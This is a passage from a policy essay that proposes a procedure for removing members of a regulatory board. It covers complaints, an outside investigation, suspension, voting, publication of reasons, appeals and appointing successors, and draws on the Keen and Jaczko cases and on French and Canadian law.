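- becoming permanently unable to do the work.

The rule should add that votes, written dissents, requests for information and public safety warnings are never grounds for removal. This protects a member like Keen, whom the government faulted for how she handled a licensing decision. A closed list of grounds is quick to apply but may not cover a new kind of misconduct. The legislature could later add a ground that applies only to future conduct.

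Any two board members, the inspector general or the appointing authority could file a complaint. Staff and the public would take their complaints to the inspector general, who could forward serious ones without naming the source. If anyone could start the process directly, an operator might file constant complaints to keep a strict member busy. An official from outside the board would have ten days to reject complaints that allege none of the listed grounds for removal.

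An investigator from outside the board would then establish the facts, so that a majority can't act as both accuser and judge. A court could keep a list of retired judges and experienced investigators and pick one at random, so that neither side chooses. The investigation is the slowest step. The inspector general's first inquiry into Gregory Jaczko took seven months, so a 90-day limit would be tight for a complicated case, and the court should be able to extend it once by 60 days.

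The member would receive the findings and the evidence, with witnesses' names removed only where they faced a real risk of retaliation. The member would have 30 days to reply in writing and could ask for a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses. Hearings would normally be public, except those dealing with security secrets or someone's health. This procedure prevents removal on vague charges such as a loss of confidence, but it adds another month.

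Most members facing removal should keep working until their case is decided. Suspension is justified when a member might leak secrets, destroy evidence or threaten witnesses. France also allows colleagues to suspend a member who is unable to serve, by a three-quarters vote. But a majority could use suspension to keep an opponent out of an important licence vote. Suspension should therefore require the investigator's agreement, be paid, and last no more than 60 days unless the investigator agrees to renew it.

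The other members would vote within 14 days of the reply or hearing, using the thresholds above. Members who filed the complaint as victims or witnesses should not vote. On a small board, this may leave too few voters, and the case would then go to the tribunal. France's secret ballot protects members from a vindictive chair, but it also lets them remove a colleague without defending the decision. An open vote seems better for a public board, because the investigator has already protected the witnesses.

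Within a week, the board would publish its reasons, the vote and the member's reply. The reasons should state the ground for removal and the evidence. Members who voted against removal could publish their own reasons. Publication makes it harder to disguise a policy dispute as misconduct, though it may embarrass a member leaving because of illness. In such cases, the board could publish only that the member was permanently unable to serve.

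The member would then have 21 days to appeal. A court would check whether the ground was on the list, whether the evidence supported it and whether the board had followed the procedure. The court would have 60 days to decide and could reinstate the member. Keen's case took more than a year to reach a judgment, and by then a win would have made little difference. The drawback of an appeal that can restore a member is that the seat cannot go to a permanent successor until the court has ruled.

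A temporary member could fill the seat during an appeal. Canada's nuclear law allows the cabinet to appoint temporary members for up to six months, which would be long enough. However, the cabinet can appoint them whenever it thinks this is necessary, and the law doesn't limit how many. A safer rule would allow one temporary member for each suspended or disputed seat, chosen from a list the board has approved in advance.

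The search for a successor should start on the day of the vote and run alongside the appeal. The appointing authority would have 60 days to name someone, who could take office once the appeal failed. France sets the same 60-day limit after a death or resignation. If the authority misses it, the board has 30 days to propose its own candidate. The French deadline does not expressly cover a member whom colleagues have voted out, so a drafter should add that case. Where a legislature must confirm the successor, the rule should also set a date for that vote, or a seat that took 232 days to clear could stay empty for much longer.
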